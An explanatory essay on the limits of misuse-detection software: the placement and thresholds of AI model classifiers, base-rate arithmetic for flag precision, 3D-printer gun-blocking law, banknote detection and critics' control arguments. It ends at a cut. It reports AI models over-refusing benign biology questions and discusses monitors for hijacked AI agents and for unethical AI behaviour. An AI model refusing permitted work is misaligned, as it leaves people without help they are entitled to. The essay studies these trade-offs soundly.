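# The Limits of Software That Detects Misuse and Refuses

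## How software detects misuse and refuses

Misuse detection software examines a request, a file, a user or a pattern of behaviour and estimates whether it is part of a harmful use. Refusal is any response that withholds what the person asked for, from an error message to a locked account. Many products now do both. Colour copiers and photo-editing programs refuse to reproduce banknotes, and AI models refuse to help with chemical weapons. Proposed laws would require 3D printers to reject gun parts, and US law calls for cars that limit impaired drivers. Copiers and chatbots work very differently, but both have to judge whether a use is acceptable from incomplete evidence, and the same arithmetic applies to their errors.

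### From signal to response

Software that detects misuse first collects a signal, such as the pixels of a scanned page or the words of a request. It then computes a score, usually a number that rises as misuse looks more likely, and compares it with a threshold. If the score is higher, the software flags the input and responds as its designers specified. Engineers call the part that scores and compares a classifier.

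*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built at the company Reflection AI to catch people using its language model, Beam, for computer crime. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it computes a large set of internal numbers called activations. The detector reads 5,120 of these numbers per token and produces a harm score between 0 and 1. It flags a request at the first token whose score passes a threshold. In one recorded request, the score stays near zero for the opening words and climbs as the request continues. To set the threshold, the researchers ran the detector on 3,846 harmless sessions and looked for the cut-off that would flag at most 1% of them, or at most 5% for a looser setting. The data had no natural cut-off, so the threshold depended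 on how many false alarms the team chose to accept.

Designers decide separately what the software does after it flags something. A copier stops the job and alerts the user. AI companies have more options. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the system blocks some requests outright, including attempts to copy out a model's internal reasoning. Flagged requests about offensive hacking go to an older, less capable model, and the system notifies the user. If users have turned off this switching, the conversation pauses instead, and they can edit the message or choose the weaker model themselves.

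A model can also answer in part. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, trains its models to give "safe completions", which help as much as possible without the detail that would enable harm. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes a technical question about igniting fireworks, to which GPT-5 withheld the electrical specifications but offered pointers to safety standards and a list of things to ask a supplier.

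Other responses apply to the user's account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of the company's most capable models, lists extra monitoring, stricter blocking, a prompt to apply for verified access, loss of the advanced biology or cybersecurity functions, suspension, and a ban. Verified access gives fuller capabilities to people whose identity or profession the company has checked.

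### What a detector looks for

Known files are the easiest misuse to detect. An operator keeps a list of short fingerprints computed from forbidden files, and the software computes the fingerprint of each new file and checks it against the list. A match is close to proof that the file is forbidden, so false alarms are rare. However, the method can't detect forbidden files that nobody has listed yet.

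It is harder for software to detect a whole category of object, such as any banknote or any gun frame, including ones that nobody has listed. The Bank for International Settlements' *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004) announced a system that prevents computers and imaging tools from capturing or reproducing the image of a protected note. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), a group of central banks, developed it. Unlike most others who want software to recognise an object, central banks design the object themselves. According to Currency News, the system relies on a digital watermark embedded in the note's artwork. A gun frame, the part of a pistol that houses the firing mechanism, has no such mark, so software has to identify it by shape, and harmless objects can have similar shapes.

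The third possible target of detection is the user's purpose. A chemistry teacher preparing a safety lesson and a would-be poisoner can ask in the same words which household chemicals give off a dangerous gas when mixed, so no analysis of the sentence can tell them apart. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, covers this question, and ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that it includes an instruction to assume good intent. That is a sensible guess about who usually asks, but it is hardly a way to detect purpose.

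Most real domains mix these cases. When Alfano and colleagues sorted computer security techniques for their training data, they classed writing a patch as always harmless and stealing credentials as always harmful. They classed dual-use techniques, such as scanning a network or testing a system by trying to break into it, as harmful only when the purpose is malicious. Evidence of the purpose behind a dual-use request has to come from outside the request, and how much of it a detector can get depends on where the detector is placed.

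### Where detection can sit

Some detectors run inside the device. The banknote check, for example, runs within the scanner or the editing program, and according to the CBCDG's *Frequently Asked Questions* it does not track how anyone uses the machine. This kind of detector protects privacy and needs no history of use, so it suits a target that is visible in the item itself. It is of little use against a harmful purpose because it collects no information about the person.

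AI companies often put a separate filter before or after the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic built such filters to catch requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier system had one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's answer. The newer design reads the answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless on its own. This increased the compute needed to run the filter by about 50%. To reduce it, the team added a first classifier that used less compute, read everything and passed about a tenth of the traffic to a more compute-intensive one. Exchanges flagged at the first stage are checked again rather than refused, so many false alarms are acceptable there. The final version, whose first stage reads activations much as the Reflection AI detector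 does, flagged 0.05% of exchanges in a trial on live traffic, while the company's earlier system had refused 0.38%.

Developers can also train the model itself to detect misuse, by rewarding it for declining harmful requests. The model gives no separate harm score, but its refusals can be evaluated like a detector's flags, by counting how often it refuses harmful prompts and how often it refuses harmless ones. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares separate monitors with the models' own refusals in this way and finds that the monitors did no better when both raised false alarms equally often. An additional detector may still help if it makes mistakes on different requests. OpenAI gives that as its reason for training its model's refusals on biology separately from the classifiers that monitor the same subject.

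Reviewing an account's history gives the widest view of a user's activity. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-6 Astra includes a user who splits a harmful task into steps that are each permissible alone and spreads them across sessions, accounts and tools. A filter that checks one exchange at a time would allow every step. OpenAI therefore sends accounts that cross certain risk thresholds to deeper automated review and, in some cases, to human reviewers. It also applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it has assessed as higher risk. Anthropic likewise considers what it calls account trust signals.

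### Four outcomes and three rates

Wherever the detector is placed, each use is either harmful or legitimate, and the detector either flags it or lets it through, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Harmful use | Legitimate use |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Let through | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Three rates summarise the counts in these cells. Sensitivity, usually called recall in the AI literature, is the share of harmful uses that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of legitimate uses that it lets through, and the remaining share, which it wrongly flags, is the false-positive rate. Precision is the share of flagged uses that are harmful.

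$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

Sensitivity is calculated only from harmful cases and specificity only from legitimate ones, so neither changes when misuse becomes rarer, provided the cases within each group stay alike. Precision depends on both groups and changes a great deal. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, reports precision at assumed misuse rates of 1%, 5% and 10% because a test set that is half harmful is a poor guide to how many wrong flags a moderator will face in practice.

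### Why most flags can be wrong

The missing ingredient is the base rate, the share of all uses that are harmful before any detector looks at them. Write $\pi$ for the base rate, $s$ for sensitivity and $c$ for specificity, and pick one use at random. The chance that it is harmful and flagged is $\pi s$. The chance that it is legitimate and flagged anyway is $(1-\pi)(1-c)$. Precision is the first of these as a share of all flags, which is Bayes' rule applied to a detector:

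$$\text{precision} = P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)(1-c)}$$

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its detector is 99% right on both kinds. Of the 100 harmful requests it catches 99 and misses one. Of the 999,900 legitimate requests it wrongly flags 1%, or 9,999. The flagged pile holds 10,098 requests, and 99 of them are harmful:

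$$\text{precision} = \frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.0098$$

About 1% of the detector's flags are correct. On a test set split evenly between harmful and legitimate requests, 99% of its flags would be correct. Overlooking this difference is called the base-rate fallacy.

Catching more of the harmful requests barely improves precision. A detector that caught all 100 would still have a precision of about 1%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise precision to roughly one half. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) similarly concludes that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in the performance of software that monitors computer networks for break-ins.

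When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alerts can be false. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors meant to notice when an attacker has taken over an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools. One of them ranks a random attack above a random non-attack about 88% of the time. With attacks at 2% of cases and a threshold meant to catch 80% of them, its precision (the share of alerts that were real attacks) was 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. When attacks were 0.1% of cases, precision fell to 0.4%. Precision also depended on the harmless cases used. At the 2% attack rate, it was 11.7% when all of them were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them were cases that detectors easily mistake for attacks.

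The base rate is hard to know because counting harmful requests requires a reliable way to recognise them. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict unethical behaviour by AI models, assumes a rate of 8%, taken from the share of user queries that are malicious. It treats a monitor as informative if it misses no more than 25% of the bad cases and at least 70% of its flags are correct. A monitor that only just met both conditions would flag about 2.8% of harmless cases. If only one case in 10,000 were harmful, around 0.3% of the same monitor's flags would be correct. Even Anthropic's flag rate of 0.05% amounts to 500 flags per million exchanges, so if 100 of those million were harmful, at most one flag in five could be correct.

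A low-precision detector can still be useful. In the worked example, a flagged request is about 98 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random, and the number of requests left to search falls from a million to about ten thousand. Whether 1% precision is tolerable depends on what happens after a flag. Banning people on a flag alone would be indefensible, because about a hundred innocent users would be banned for every guilty one, but a flag may be a perfectly good reason to run a second check. A second detector, equally accurate and with errors unrelated to those of the first, would reduce the flagged requests to about 98 harmful and 100 legitimate ones, and would miss one more harmful request. Real detectors tend to make mistakes on the same difficult requests, so the actual gain is smaller.

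*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting for some time before responding to an alert about a possible network intruder. Acting on every alert is costly when intruders are rare, but ignoring alerts makes the detector pointless.

### Moving the threshold

Raising a detector's threshold flags fewer legitimate users but lets more misuse through, and lowering it does the opposite. Alfano and colleagues report results for both of their settings on the same test sessions. The strict setting caught 80.2% of harmful sessions and flagged 0.98% of harmless ones, while the loose setting caught 94.1% and flagged 5.44%. If 100 of a million sessions were harmful, a rate chosen for illustration, the strict setting would catch about 80 of them and flag about 9,800 harmless sessions. The loose setting would catch about 94 and flag about 54,400.

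| Setting | Harmful sessions caught | Harmful sessions missed | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80 | 20 | about 9,800 | 0.8% |
| Loose | 94 | 6 | about 54,400 | 0.2% |

The loose setting catches 14 additional harmful sessions and flags about 44,600 additional harmless ones, or about 3,200 for each extra catch. That ratio overstates the burden on an average user, because the researchers chose harmless sessions that were hard to classify. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the detector flagged 0.09% and 0.56% at the two settings, roughly a tenth of the rate on the hard sessions. The false alarms are concentrated among people whose legitimate work looks like an attack. Which setting is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

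A better detector can catch more misuse without flagging more safe requests, but some common summary scores don't show how much detectors differ in this respect. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) reports almost the same F1, a score that combines precision and recall, for its own classifier (88.8%) and a DeepSeek model (88.5%) on requests. With each threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe items, its own classifier caught 78.6% of harmful requests and the DeepSeek model caught 46.6%.

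When a company updates a safeguard, the threshold and the quality of the detector often change together. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including a "safety margin" of questions that were very likely benign. The company later rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related transfers to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic attributes the change to the classifier getting better at telling benign questions from dual-use ones, and says it checked that the new version still generally caught harmful content. By contrast, OpenAI's newer model refused more requests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was meant to refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, while the false positive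 rate on benign requests rose from 1% to 4.7%. These figures are not enough to determine whether the newer detector is better at telling harmful requests from benign ones or only has a stricter threshold.

People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what to build. They disagree about whether software can recognise a harmful purpose at all, and whether people who intend harm will adapt or turn to another tool. They also disagree about who should bear the consequences of each kind of error, and what evidence a safety feature should need before the law requires it in every product.

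## The case for building detection into products

Supporters of built-in detection argue that it can prevent enough harm to be worth having, even though it will miss some misuse and block some legitimate use. Everytown for Gun Safety, a US group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, makes this case for 3D printers. It sponsored AB 2047, a California bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that will require consumer 3D printers to block the printing of gun parts. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2026. Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) makes a similar case for cars. AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI already run misuse classifiers on their own models.

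### Why a partial barrier might be enough

Some people who misuse products plan carefully, but others act on impulse or because the means are at hand, and detection may stop this second group. A drunk driver usually just wants to get home and hasn't prepared to get around a detector in the car. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047* (2026), an analysis of the June version of the bill, quotes Everytown on two groups of gun makers: criminals who run underground selling operations, and teenagers "tempted to use a home 3-D printer". A teenager who has downloaded a design out of curiosity has put in little effort and may stop if the printer refuses. GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, says 3D printing has lowered the skill needed to make a gun, so it wants countermeasures in the printers' hardware, software and materials. It borrows the idea from Design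 Against Crime, a British approach that tries to reduce opportunities for crime through product design.

Supporters also value built-in checks because they act before any harm occurs. Most US gun law works at the point of sale, where a dealer runs a background check and records who bought the serial-numbered gun. Someone who prints a gun at home skips these steps. Everytown's *Printing Violence* (2025) counts six states that explicitly ban unlicensed people from printing firearms, but concedes that such laws are very hard to enforce because the printing happens in private. In *Newsom Signs Sweeping California Gun-Safety Package, Drawing Praise From Legislators and Advocates* (2026), Bauer-Kahan says AB 2047 "stops these weapons at the source".

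In California, detection is also simpler for a printer than for a chatbot. State law already forbids anyone but a licensed manufacturer to print a gun, whatever the purpose, so the software only has to recognise the object, not judge the user's intentions. That advantage disappears in states where people may legally make their own guns.

The next step is arithmetic. A barrier that determined people get past can still prevent many cases if enough of the others give up. Let $N$ be the number of attempts at misuse and $k$ the share that casual users make. For each group, let $b$ be the chance that the check stops an attempt, and $g$ the chance that a person it stops gives up instead of finding a substitute, meaning another tool or route to the same result. Then

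$$\text{cases prevented} = N\,\big[\,k\,b_{\text{casual}}\,g_{\text{casual}} + (1-k)\,b_{\text{determined}}\,g_{\text{determined}}\,\big]$$

In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 misuse attempts are casual and 400 are determined. The check stops 80% of the casual attempts, and half of those people give up, which prevents 240 cases. It stops only 10% of the determined attempts, and a tenth of those people give up, which prevents four more. The check therefore prevents about a quarter of all the misuse, but almost none of the misuse by determined users. If only 100 of the 1,000 attempts were casual, the same check would prevent 49 cases, or about 5%. The argument for detection therefore depends heavily on how many misusers are casual and how readily they give up.

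For guns, the evidence on whether makers are casual users is mixed. *Privately Made Firearms*, a report by the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), covers guns that people made without a manufacturer's licence, whether from kits, with printers or by other means. Where police knew the age of the person who had the gun, the share under 25 rose from 33% in 2017–2021 to 39% in 2022–2023, and the share under 18 rose from 3.8% to 6.0%. This fits the picture of young and perhaps impulsive users, but a person caught with a gun did not necessarily make it. In the trafficking investigations that ATF opened between 2017 and 2021, only three of the 421 traffickers of known age were under 18. Those investigations targeted people suspected of trafficking, so they can't show how many makers are casual. Everytown's own examples include a 14-year-old in Detroit and a 16-year-old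 in Utica, New York, who were running small gun businesses and so had more reason to persist after a refusal than a teenager who was merely curious.

Finally, supporters object to holding detection to a standard that no other safety device meets. Cars have seat belts even though they fail to save some of the people who wear them. The June version of AB 2047 required performance standards to set acceptable rates of both false positives and false negatives, but barred them from demanding that a detector miss nothing. The supporters' argument seems right as far as it goes, since a detector that can be beaten may still be useful if most people won't try to beat it. But a seat belt rarely stops anyone from making a legitimate journey, while a detector must distinguish misuse from legitimate use and will sometimes block the wrong people. Supporters therefore need to show that it prevents enough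 harm to outweigh its errors.

### Cars and AI models

The partial-barrier argument is probably strongest for drunk driving. The misuse is common, the harm is well documented, and few of the people responsible are skilled at defeating electronics. MADD's *HALT Drunk Driving Law* supports the US law that directs regulators to require impairment detection in new cars. MADD wants the technology to be passive, so that sober drivers wouldn't have to do anything or even notice it, and compares it to seat belts and airbags. MADD also rejects any system that gives the government or the police access to information.

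MADD expects the cost to be small. It says a software update could add impairment detection for as little as a few dollars per vehicle in cars that already have a camera monitoring the driver. It estimates that a breath-based system would initially cost $150 to $200. It also cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that the technology would save more than 10,000 lives a year. By MADD's own count, drunk driving kills 32 people a day, or about 11,700 a year, so the technology would have to prevent more than 85% of these deaths. The estimate is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because reaching it would require nearly all cars to have the technology and the technology to stop nearly every drunk driver. But a system that prevented only a tenth of these deaths would still save more than 1,000 lives a year.

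MADD says the technology to detect impaired drivers exists today, and lists suppliers that have announced it. One of them, Smart Eye, expects to have its system in two Japanese car models in 2028. These announcements show that companies expect to sell impairment detection, but they give little information about how often it would stop a sober driver.

For AI models, the argument depends more on users' lack of skill than on temptation. A novice would gain the most from a model's help with a chemical or biological weapon, and is also less likely than an expert to know how to get past a filter. A filter that experts can defeat may therefore still stop the people the model would help most. The possible harm is also much greater than with a single gun or car, so preventing even a few cases could justify considerable inconvenience.

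AI companies also have practical advantages over printer makers. When a model runs on the company's own servers, the company can run every request through the classifier and update it for all users at once. A printer stays in its owner's home for years and may never connect to the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI combine several safeguards, so each safeguard only has to catch some of what the others miss.

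### From design file to printed part

A 3D-printed object starts as a digital model, which someone draws in computer-aided design (CAD) software or downloads. The user usually exports the model as an STL file, a common format that describes the object's surface as a mesh of triangles. A program called a slicer then cuts the model into thin horizontal layers and works out how the printer should build each one. It outputs G-code, a long list of machine instructions that specify where to move the nozzle, how hot to make it and how much plastic to push out.

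The printer receives these instructions over Wi-Fi, through a cloud service or by USB. Its firmware, the software built into the machine, carries them out layer by layer. Everytown points out that the process is the same for a gun as for a figurine. In ordinary printing, none of the software needs to identify the object.

In the US, people often print only part of a gun. Everytown says that the most common type has a printed frame or receiver, the part that US law regulates as the firearm, and that the maker buys the other parts, which need no background check. Other designs replace commercial gun parts with ordinary hardware such as metal tubes, and a few are almost entirely plastic. People also print conversion devices, small parts that turn a semi-automatic gun into a machine gun. A blocking system therefore has to recognise individual parts, some of them small, not just complete guns.

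### Where the check could sit

The June version of AB 2047 described two designs in detail and left room for others. In the firmware design, the printer submits every set of instructions to a detection algorithm and refuses to start if the algorithm flags them. This covers all files, whichever slicer the user prefers. However, the instructions, called G-code, describe the path of the nozzle, so the software has to work out the object's shape from thousands of small movements. Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill* reports that opponents worry this analysis may need more computing power than a consumer printer has. The manufacturer might then run the check on a remote server, which would mean uploading users' designs and relying on an internet connection.

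The alternative is to check the file in the slicer, before it generates the printer's instructions. The slicer has the whole three-dimensional model and runs on an ordinary computer, with more processing power than a printer. Columbia University's *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing*, a set of detectors and tests, treats this as the easiest place to intervene. But a check in the slicer does little good if the printer also accepts instructions from slicers without one. The bill's version of this design therefore limits the printer to a single approved slicer or similar program, which may be the manufacturer's own.

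A handshake between the slicer and the printer could loosen that restriction. The bill mentions "handshake authentication" as a possible way to remain compatible with open-source software, but does not explain how it would work. Typically, an approved slicer would check the model and attach a digital signature to the instructions, and the printer would verify the signature before starting. Several slicers could then qualify, as long as each ran the check. The California Senate Judiciary Committee notes that any such alternative would have to be at least as effective and as hard to defeat as the other two designs.

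### Matching files and matching shapes

Wherever the check runs, it needs a way to recognise a gun part. The simplest is to compare the file's fingerprint with a list taken from a library of known gun designs, which takes about a millisecond. But a copy that differs in any way has a different fingerprint, even if it would print an identical object.

Geometric similarity search compares shapes instead. One of Columbia University's detectors computes a signature from the way the object's surface would naturally vibrate, much as a bell's shape determines its overtones. Mathematically, it uses the values $\lambda_i$ that solve

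$$\Delta f_i = -\lambda_i f_i, \qquad 0 = \lambda_0 < \lambda_1 \le \lambda_2 \le \cdots$$

on each connected surface. Here $f_i$ is a pattern of vibration, and $\Delta$, the Laplace–Beltrami operator, measures how the pattern at each point differs from its average nearby. Every shape has its own list of values, although in rare cases two different shapes share one. Turning or moving the object leaves the list unchanged. Making the object $a$ times larger divides every value by $a^2$, so the ratios between the values stay the same. Rebuilding the surface from different triangles changes them only slightly, provided the shape is preserved. The software can therefore store a list for each known part and flag any new object whose list is close enough. In Columbia's tests on one kind of conversion device, this worked far better than matching files.

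Software that looks for designs "close enough" to a gun part needs a similarity threshold. A looser threshold catches more altered versions of the part but also flags more brackets and pipes that happen to resemble it. Exact matching rarely flags such harmless objects.

Both methods still compare new files with old ones. The Columbia University team says its detectors would miss a genuinely new design that was not in their catalogue. The bill goes somewhat further, defining the algorithm as one that determines whether a file can be used to produce a firearm or an illegal part, which would include new designs. Its minimum requirement is narrower. The algorithm must be able to use a library of files that people commonly share online, detect those files and modified versions of them, and receive regular updates. This minimum looks achievable for well-known designs, but meeting the full definition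 would require software that could tell what a part does from an unfamiliar shape.

Supporters say the technology is ready. Lieb (2026), in *'It's not going to work'*, an Associated Press story, quotes Julian Chultarsky of Physna, an Ohio geometric search company, who calls the technique "mature" and "ready to be applied to this problem". Physna has a commercial interest, since a legal requirement would create a large market for its product. The Columbia researchers also conclude that the technology is ready, which gives the claim some independent support, but they describe their own system as a prototype. Finding similar parts in a company's catalogue is also easier than deciding whether to stop a stranger's printer. An engineer can ignore a bad search result, but a hobbyist has to find a way to appeal if the printer refuses to make a harmless bracket.

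### Banknotes as a precedent

Supporters of printer blocking can point to banknote detection, a similar system that has been in use for more than twenty years. Central banks announced it in 2004 and said that leading hardware and software makers had adopted it voluntarily. Besides the digital watermark, a copier can look for a pattern of five small circles. Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, noticed this pattern in 2002 while experimenting with a colour copier that refused to copy euro notes.

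The precedent shows that manufacturers can put a detector into mass-market products without most customers ever noticing it. The check also doesn't track anyone, which answers part of the privacy objection to printer blocking. The central banks aimed the system at people with ordinary computers and imaging tools, the casual misusers on whom the partial-barrier argument depends.

It is hard to establish whether banknote detection in copiers has reduced counterfeiting. Central banks introduced notes that were more difficult to copy in the same years, so any fall in forgery can't be attributed to the software alone. Police records also don't include people who give up when a copier refuses. The system plausibly deters people who would otherwise try copying a note on an office machine, but that is an inference from how it works, so the banknote case doesn't prove that built-in detection reduces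 crime.

Gun designs are also harder to detect than banknotes. There are relatively few banknote designs, and central banks can mark each new one for detection. A 2023 study that Everytown cites found more than 1,000 distinct gun designs in 2,100 places online. Many of their designers oppose gun control altogether and have no reason to mark their files for a detector.

A forger can't freely change a banknote's design, because the copy has to look like a real note, whereas a gun frame only has to work. Printed frames that take commercial parts are a partial exception, because they have to fit those parts and so some of their dimensions can't vary much. This helps the supporters' case, since it may make the most common American type easier to recognise than a gun designed from scratch.

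Legitimate uses also differ. Few people need an exact full-size copy of a banknote, so a false alarm or an overbroad rule does little harm. But 3D printers make a huge range of mechanical parts, and some share shapes with gun components.

### How many printed guns there are

The most widely quoted figures on printed guns come from Everytown, which collected them from police departments. According to WYSU's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025), twenty cities with five years of data recovered 32 printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024. That is roughly a tenfold rise, or an increase of about 916%, though supporters usually describe it as 1,000%. Printed guns remain a small share of all the guns that police recover, and CBS News reports that they are also few compared with ghost guns (untraceable homemade guns) assembled from kits.

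Federal figures are much larger, but they include more than printed guns. ATF counted 1,629 privately made guns that police recovered and submitted for tracing in 2017, and 27,490 in 2023. These totals include conversion devices, which are not complete guns, as well as guns made from kits, and the report does not give a separate number for printed guns. ATF thinks part of the increase comes from police getting better at identifying and reporting privately made guns, but it also believes that many recovered guns never enter its system. In August 2024 it improved its tracing software to record printed guns and devices, so later federal data may be more useful.

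| Source | What it counts | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| WYSU, citing Everytown | Printed guns recovered in twenty US cities | 32 (2020) | 325 (2024) |
| ATF | All privately made guns traced nationally, including kits and conversion devices | 1,629 (2017) | 27,490 (2023) |
| ATF | Conversion devices traced nationally, printed or not | 658 (2019) | 5,816 (2023) |
| Columbia University | Seizures by New York City police, which it describes as printed guns | about 100 (2019) | over 600 (2022) |

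The New York figures show more than 600 printed guns seized in 2022, but Everytown's show only 325 recovered in 2024 across twenty cities, including New York. Either the numbers fell sharply or the two sources count different things. The New York total may include other homemade guns. Until police departments record printed guns consistently, the direction of the trend is more reliable than any single number.

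Although the totals are small, Everytown argues that lawmakers should act before they become large. Nick Suplina, Everytown's senior vice president of law and policy, says in The Daily Record's *Gun safety advocates warn of surge in untraceable 3D-printed weapons in US* (2025) that recoveries are "doubling or tripling year over year" in certain major cities. Average growth across the twenty cities was slower, at about 79% a year. Doubling every year would have produced 512 recoveries in 2024. If growth continued at 79% a year, recoveries would still rise another tenfold within four years.

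Suplina compares this with the early spread of gun kits, which federal rules did not clearly cover until 2022. Everytown credits the 2022 rule and new state laws with reducing the use of kit guns in crime, and says that people who want to evade the law are now turning to printers. The national count of privately made guns leveled off, with 27,232 in 2022 and 27,490 in 2023, though it can't show whether printed guns were replacing kits. If Everytown's account is correct, it supports the view that making an easy route harder reduces its use. It also suggests that some people switch to another route, which reduces the number of cases a barrier prevents.

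Waiting for better evidence also has a drawback, even if the number of printed guns is still small, because each year of delay adds to the number of printers that AB 2047 will never cover. According to Everytown's *LEADING THE WAY* (2026), the law applies to future sales of consumer printers, and only after the state has adopted technical standards and manufacturers have had time to comply. Printers that people already own will keep working without the check. Lieb reports an industry estimate of more than 3 million 3D printers worldwide, up from about 30,000 in 2012.

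## The case against making tools judge their users

Critics oppose built-in detection for largely unrelated reasons. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, urges people to reject print-blocking laws whatever they think of gun control, because printer owners would lose control over their machines. In *3D Printer Surveillance*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) accepts the policy goals but expects the method to fail for the same reason as digital rights management (DRM), the software locks that limit what people can do with films, music or devices they have bought. Adafruit Industries, which makes open-source hardware, expects many false alarms and extra costs for schools, small manufacturers and volunteer programmers, according to 3D Printing Industry's *Adafruit Warns of Flaws in the New Firearm Screening Bills*.

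The National Rifle Association (NRA) objects to the goal of blocking homemade guns. John Commerford, who runs its lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, told Lieb that homemade guns are an American tradition as old as the country, and that laws requiring blocking restrict only people who obey the law.

A perfect detector, which recognised every gun part, never stopped a harmless print and worked offline, would remove Schneier's objection and most of Adafruit's. EFF would still object that the owner can't remove the software and that someone could give it new targets. The NRA would probably object more strongly, since a perfect detector would end a practice it considers constitutionally protected. The groups do borrow from each other. NRA-ILA (2025) warned of an expanding "surveillance state of gun owners" and of the suppression of widely useful technology, which is close to EFF's language. But a gun-rights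 group's use of a privacy argument doesn't make the argument stronger or weaker.

### Control of a general-purpose machine

The writer Cory Doctorow gave the best-known version of the control argument in *The Coming War on General Computation* (2011). He begins with bank robbers, who all drive away on wheels. No legislature would respond by regulating wheels, because nobody can make a wheel that works for everyone except robbers. But a legislature could ban hands-free phones in cars, because a car without one is still a car. Doctorow thinks legislators follow a rule of thumb that a complicated, specialised product can lose a feature and remain useful, while a simple, general one can't.

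A general-purpose computer can run any program, and according to Doctorow nobody knows how to build one that runs every program except the forbidden ones. Demanding a computer that won't run one particular program sounds as modest as demanding a car without a phone, because computers are complicated and each program looks like a feature. The closest approximation is an ordinary computer with additional software that watches for the forbidden program and stops it. Many owners would remove that software if they could, so the manufacturer has to hide it or lock it in place, and Doctorow calls the result a computer with spyware.

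DRM is his main evidence. A film company encrypts a file and supplies a player that unlocks it. The player must contain the key, so the company has to hide the key from the person whose computer runs the player. Some people will find it anyway, so the company must also stop them from telling others. Each step requires more control over other people's machines or a new law against looking inside them. Sony's software on 6 million music CDs, for example, blocked attempts to copy them and hid itself from the computer's owner, but unauthorised copying continued.

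EFF expects the same sequence with printers. The instructions for printing a simple rectangular part can run to 173,490 lines, and EFF says the small computers inside many printers could never turn such a file back into a shape and compare it with a library of guns. It expects many manufacturers to tie each printer to one approved slicer instead, and to make the printer reject instructions without that slicer's digital signature. Owners would then depend on the manufacturer for new features and repairs, and might be unable to use the printer if the company closed. EFF cites a precedent from the printer maker Bambu Lab, whose firmware updates made it harder to use the open-source slicer OrcaSlicer until customers protested and won some concessions. A legal mandate could give manufacturers an excuse to refuse such concessions.

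Banknote detection is compatible with Doctorow's argument, although it is an obvious objection to it. Copiers and photo editors have refused to reproduce banknotes for more than twenty years, and general-purpose computers are still available. A photo editor with the check refuses an image of a banknote, but the computer's owner can install another editor without the check. Central banks could accept that gap because new notes are also hard to copy convincingly. Such a check can therefore coexist with a general-purpose computer if the people who want the check will tolerate an easy way around it.

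The harder a check must be to remove, the more control it takes from the owner. The version of Washington State's HB 2321 that Adafruit criticised required printers to resist bypass even by users with significant technical skill. A manufacturer probably could not meet that standard without locking the firmware. California dropped two restrictions from AB 2047 before enacting it. The June version made it a misdemeanour to disable the blocking software with intent to make guns, and one of its two main designs limited the printer to a single slicer. Because the enacted law contains neither provision, EFF's complaint that California would criminalise open-source software no longer applies.

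Federal law may still restrict removing a gun check from a 3D printer. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998 to protect DRM, restricts breaking software locks on devices as well as on films. In October 2026 the lawyer Michael Weinberg reported that the US Copyright Office intended to renew an exemption for unlocking 3D printers. The exemption has covered people who want to use another company's printing material, so it may not protect someone who removes a gun check.

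A printer is also less general than a computer. Its instructions are a finite list of movements, so a computer with enough power can always work out the shape they would produce, even if it can't determine what the shape is for. Requiring signed instructions restricts the printer but not the computer next to it, which can still run any program. This is a loss for people who modify their printers, but a smaller one than Doctorow describes.

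The control argument is weakest for AI models that run on a company's own servers, because the user never controlled those machines. *Not a war on computing*, a reply to Doctorow from the Texas digital rights group EFF-Austin, denied that there was a war on computers and predicted that storage and heavy processing would move to the cloud. That has happened with AI, and companies can now refuse requests without anyone having to lock a customer's computer. The argument still applies fully to models that people download and run themselves, because a refusal they can't remove would require control over their hardware.

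### Shapes, code and text

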